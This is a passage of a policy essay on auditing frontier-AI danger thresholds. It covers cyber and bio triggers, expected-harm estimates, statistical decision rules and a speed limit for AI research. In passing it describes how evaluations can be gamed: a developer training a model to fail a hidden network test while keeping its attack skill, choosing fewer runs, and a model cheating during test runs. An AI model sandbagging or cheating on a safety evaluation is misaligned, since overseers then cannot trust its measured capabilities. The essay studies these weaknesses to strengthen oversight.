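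An auditor can't solve this by promising less certainty, because criteria that are too vague for a thorough audit are also too vague for a limited one. The auditor can still report on matters that have suitable criteria, such as whether Northmere's safety committee met before the release, but a clean report on those matters wouldn't cover whether N-3 had crossed the threshold.

When a law is too vague to audit against, ICAEW recommends a "basis of preparation", in which managers explain how they have applied the law to their organisation and why. The auditor then uses both the law and this document as criteria. A developer could do the same for its own threshold by keeping the broad wording and publishing the test, budget and pass mark separately. OpenAI's canary tests for GPT-5.3-Codex were a step towards this, but passing them didn't determine the verdict.

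### What a threshold has to fix in advance

Two evaluators can get consistent results only if the threshold specifies who is attacking, what they must achieve and what the result is compared with. It must also fix the test version, tools, computing budget and number of runs. If it leaves any of these open, an evaluator can change the verdict without breaking a rule.

To keep the threshold neutral, the developer has to choose the decision rule before it sees the results, name the person who will apply the rule, and limit its own ability to change the threshold later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has sections on responsibility for risk management and on changes to the framework. An auditor also needs records, including those of runs that the evaluators abandoned.

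OpenAI's recent ratings show why the decision rule matters. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and the other two Critical. An outsider can't tell whether the cutoff is between 32.1% and 42.4%, or whether this benchmark affected the ratings at all.

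Astra's rating also changed in stages. Between OpenAI's first statement about the Critical level and its final rating, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet that level. Each statement may have been right, but OpenAI had not published in advance what evidence would justify moving from one to the next.

### OpenAI's threshold, rewritten

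Here is one way to make the first part of OpenAI's High cyber threshold auditable. The details are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

| Element | Rewritten threshold |
|---|---|
| Actor | A person who gives the model a goal and then leaves it to work alone |
| Task | Starting from one employee's account, take control of a simulated company network with current software, monitoring and automatic responses to intruders |
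| Baseline | The best attack software of April 2025 that doesn't use a language model, which must fail on every network |
| Test version | Version 1 of a set of ten unpublished networks, which an outside laboratory builds and keeps |
| Tools and budget | A listed set of hacking tools, a model without safeguards, and 100 million tokens per run |
| Trials | Ten runs, one on each network |
| Decision rule | The model is High if it takes control in at least three runs; evaluators repeat a run once if the model cheats, and count a second cheat as a success |
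| Responsible person | A named executive signs the verdict within seven days of the last run |
| Records | Complete logs of all runs, including abandoned ones, for ten years |
| Changes | A new version takes effect only after evaluators have tested the same two models on the old and new versions and published both results |

An auditor could check every line of this rewritten threshold, but it leaves out the second route in OpenAI's original, finding and exploiting security flaws. That route would need its own test, because a model that found hundreds of serious flaws in web browsers but couldn't complete a whole attack would otherwise stay below the threshold.

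The rewritten version also excludes a skilled hacker working alongside the model, targets such as power stations, and attackers who can afford more than 100 million tokens. OpenAI's phrase "including by" allows for ways of scaling up attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while the rewritten threshold covers only one specified way. In ISAE 3000's terms, the rewritten threshold is more reliable but less complete. The IAASB leaves the relative importance of the standard's five characteristics to professional judgement.

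A precise threshold is also of limited use if the safeguards it triggers are vague. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". An auditor could confirm that N-3 had reached the rewritten threshold and still be unable to judge whether Northmere's response was enough.

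### A common measure of harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, proposes replacing such company-by-company drafting with a minimum that applies to every developer. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but all of them would use the same measurement procedure for the minimum. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the common unit is expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

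The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it, summed over all the routes an attack can take. One of the ten cyber routes in the paper is ransomware and network takeover at large companies. Without AI, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, with $4 million of damage each:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

It then assumes that a model like Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 10%, and that 60% of the extra ones would succeed:

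5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in six of ten runs. Across all ten routes, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model.

The authors based these harm figures on their own assumptions. They divided the $500 billion estimate of annual cybercrime damage among the ten routes so that the parts would add up to the total. They warn against using the results to decide whether to release a model.

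Changing one assumption can greatly alter the result. The calculation applies the 60% success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm on this route would be $32 billion, not $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each phase of an attack, and get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap between their two success estimates but don't resolve it.

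A larger problem for setting a threshold is that most of the total does not depend on the test. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other attacks by people with little or moderate skill. A model that never finished The Last Ones would still add about $49.9 billion, almost 50 times the paper's $1 billion reference point. The $1 billion comes from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the paper's totals cover a year of mostly small attacks. The paper also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders.

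The formula is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. It assigns each kind of access a multiplier, which is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights. For vetted customers, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Restricting Mythos Preview to vetted customers would reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

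The multipliers are guesses too, but an auditor could replace them with measurements. For example, an auditor could send false applications to Northmere's vetting team and count how many it approves, or measure how often attackers get past Northmere's monitoring. OpenAI's threshold describes only what a model can do, so auditing it doesn't require this kind of check.

### The cyber trigger and the lucky run

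The proposed trigger, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, requires stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". The test uses 100 million tokens per run, fixed software for running the model, and a number of runs chosen in advance. Anterola and colleagues chose zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because any higher figure would need its own justification. They would add higher triggers for finding flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets.

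In April 2026, the common rule would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed The Last Ones. But only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. It rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, while Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The paper also wants to prevent the verdict from turning on a single noisy run. Its rule therefore requires the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact method used earlier for AISI's results, to be above zero. But that lower end is above zero after any success at all. For one success in *n* runs, it is:

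1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

This gives about 0.25% for one success in ten and about 0.025% for one success in 100, both above zero. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success", and the interval adds no protection against one lucky run.

The rule is an accurate test of whether a model can ever complete a 32-step attack, because one real success shows that it can. But a bug or an undetected cheat could also produce a single apparent success, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may not need the same safeguards as one that succeeds half the time.

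Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would give real protection. In ten runs, that takes three successes, so the rewritten OpenAI threshold uses three. Two successes would give a lower end of only about 2.5%. The next table compares how often each rule would be triggered.

| True success rate | At least 1 success in 10 | At least 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
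| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

About two-thirds of the time, the stricter rule would miss a model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. More runs would reduce the misses. With 20 runs, four successes bring the lower end above 5%, and the rule would catch the same model 59% of the time. With 50 runs, it takes seven successes, and the rule would catch the model 90% of the time, but those runs could use five billion tokens.

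Someone other than the developer should choose the number of test runs. Under the paper's rule, a model with a 10% success rate would have a 65% chance of triggering safeguards in ten runs but only a 41% chance in five, so a developer could make safeguards less likely by registering fewer runs.

Both versions put the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is dangerous. A more cautious rule would use the upper end of the interval and require safeguards unless the evaluator could show that the success rate was below, say, 5%. Ten failures in ten runs wouldn't be enough, because the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. This rule would resemble OpenAI's practice of adding safeguards when it can't rule out a capability level, except that the threshold for ruling it out would be published. It would also impose safeguards on many harmless models, or require developers to do a great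 many runs to clear them.

Whichever rule applies, the test needs wider use before it can serve as a common minimum. Anterola and colleagues note that nobody has yet independently replicated AISI's results on The Last Ones. The test also has no active defenders, which makes it easier to meet than OpenAI's High level.

### Why there is no biological trigger

The same formula works in principle for biological attacks, but there is almost no data to put into it. Cybercrime is common enough that people can correct a bad estimate against a steady record of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe any of the three, so experts have to estimate what a hypothetical attacker would achieve.

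Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Current models help most with the stages that depend on information, while the main obstacles are physical or depend on practical skill. Suppose an attack has three stages, with chances of success of 50%, 10% and 2%, so the overall chance is 0.1%. A model that makes the first stage certain raises the overall chance only to 0.2%, but one that raises the last stage to 20% raises it to 1%.

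This reasoning can also understate the risk. If an attacker has two independent routes through a stage and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and biological design software may be weakening the physical obstacles, so the paper treats those obstacles as something to monitor rather than as permanent protection.

A biological trigger would need a test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has support from more than one organisation. The paper finds no test that meets all three conditions. Written tests of planning are saturated, and tests of practical skill cover only some stages. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the process, but outsiders can't repeat them.

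The paper describes a possible future trigger. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The developer would have to act if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the increase in the chance of success passed a preset figure, such as a doubling. On the natural reading, a 10% chance of a doubling would be enough to require action. This is more cautious than the cyber rule, which requires proof of success. The experts' estimates for the hardest stages don't exist yet, so an auditor has nothing to check.

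### A speed limit for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress without estimating harm. A company would cross their threshold if its models improved at five times the normal rate or more over at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

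The earlier model must be at least three months older. The normal rate comes from a fixed past period, because a baseline that moved with recent progress could hide a steady acceleration.

The paper applies this to Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which makes the rate of increase 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, taken from two older Anthropic models, is 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as normal, well short of five times. The scores come from a chart in Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic used a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch AI's.

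The factor of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level. The paper argues that this is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold, because progress at double speed for a year and progress at five times normal speed for three months both add one extra year of progress:

(2 − 1) × 1 year = (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year

The equivalence holds only for those durations. If Anthropic kept up the Mythos rate for a year, it would gain almost 1.7 extra years of progress, more than either threshold describes, without reaching five times the normal rate. A rule based on the total extra progress over any 12 months would cover both a short burst and a long acceleration.

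A company could also change the result by delaying a release. Suppose Northmere's new model scores 25 points more than the one it released 100 days earlier. That is 5.6 times the paper's normal rate of progress, so Northmere has crossed the threshold. If it waits another 20 days, the figure falls to 4.6, which is below the threshold. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests that auditors may need to look at models before release.

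Even so, outsiders can repeat this calculation when the scores and release dates are public. They can't do that for Anthropic's announcement that it had met its research threshold. The test doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, but Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress deserves stronger safeguards whatever caused it, because defences against every other danger would have less time to catch up.

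### The costs of precision

Once a test score has consequences, developers have a reason to influence it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts broadly agreed that Goodhart's law is a problem for AI thresholds (1.20).

Companies are tempted to train models to score higher on ordinary benchmarks, but they may prefer a lower score on a test for a danger threshold. If Northmere knew which network the test used, it could remove from N-3's training data the particular techniques needed to attack that network. N-3 would then fail the test while keeping nearly all of its ability to attack other networks.

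Confidential tests make a threshold harder to audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures, not just confirm that a company followed its chosen method. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be available to the report's intended readers. A regulator could reconcile these aims by publishing the task, the budget and the pass mark while an outside laboratory kept the test networks secret. The laboratory would have to replace the networks after use, because a developer that hosted the test might keep a record of them.

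Precise tests also go out of date. Completions of The Last Ones rose from none to six in ten within a few months. A study that Ulurmak and Kurban discuss found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Scheduled revisions can deal with this if the old version stays in force until the new one is ready. Under the rewritten threshold, two models would take both versions, which would show whether a revision had made the threshold easier to avoid.

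Publishing a threshold's details can be dangerous. If a biological threshold specified the hardest laboratory step and the kind of help that gets novices past it, an attacker would know where to concentrate. In such cases, the public may have to accept a general description while accredited reviewers see the full test. Outsiders could then check that a qualified reviewer had applied the test, but they couldn't check the verdict.

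False confidence is harder to prevent because an exact number looks more certain than the evidence behind it. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below 2, the level Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the differences between Anthropic's models may be noise. A reader told only that Opus 4.5 stayed below 2 might think there was a safety margin.

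The best reply to this is to combine a number with a duty to judge. Reaching the number would always trigger the safeguards. If a model stayed below it, the responsible executive would still have to decide whether the model met the broad wording and give written reasons that addressed any contrary evidence. Road law often works this way, since a driver who stays below the speed limit can still be guilty of dangerous driving. For Northmere, this would restore much of what the rewritten threshold loses, including coverage of attacks that its test leaves out.

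An auditor could check that the executive wrote the judgement before the release and had seen all the results, but couldn't certify that the judgement was right. Schuett and colleagues' survey suggests that experts are unsure how far to rely on fixed rules. Their answers averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on release, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable.

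### Who should set the minimum?

A company that writes its own thresholds can tailor them to its models and change them quickly. It also knows things about its systems that a regulator doesn't. But its competitors will probably use different tests, and it may not set a threshold at all, in which case an auditor can't report that the company crossed one. Anterola and colleagues cite a review by METR in which only nine of 12 published safety policies had capability thresholds.

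A common minimum would make companies comparable and reduce the pressure to match a competitor's weaker trigger. It would also make the auditor's job easier, because the IAASB presumes that criteria in a law or regulation are suitable unless there are signs that they aren't. When a company designs its own criteria, the auditor may have to do more to show that they are suitable. The IAASB also considers an audit more likely to serve a rational purpose if the report's intended readers helped select the criteria.

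The main argument against a regulator's minimum is that a mistake would affect every company at once. If The Last Ones were a poor guide to real attacks, all developers would add safeguards to the wrong models, and all would have a reason to do badly on the same test. Regulators can also be slow to change a number, as the year-long gap in the chip export rules showed. Some companies might treat the minimum as all that is expected of them.

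The case for a common minimum is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where a repeatable test already exists and a regulator could add harder networks as models improve. For biology, a regulator could require companies to use a common study design and publish the uncertainty in their results, but setting a pass mark would be premature. Companies would still need their own thresholds for dangers the common test missed.

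Experts haven't settled on this division of labour. Schuett and colleagues asked whether governments and companies should set thresholds together, for example with governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them. The average response was −0.03, although participants wanted thresholds to be internationally consistent (average 1.14).

No existing law enforces a common capability minimum. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 could provide one. Until then, a developer could write the common test into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise that developer for ignoring the result, but the test wouldn't bind its competitors.
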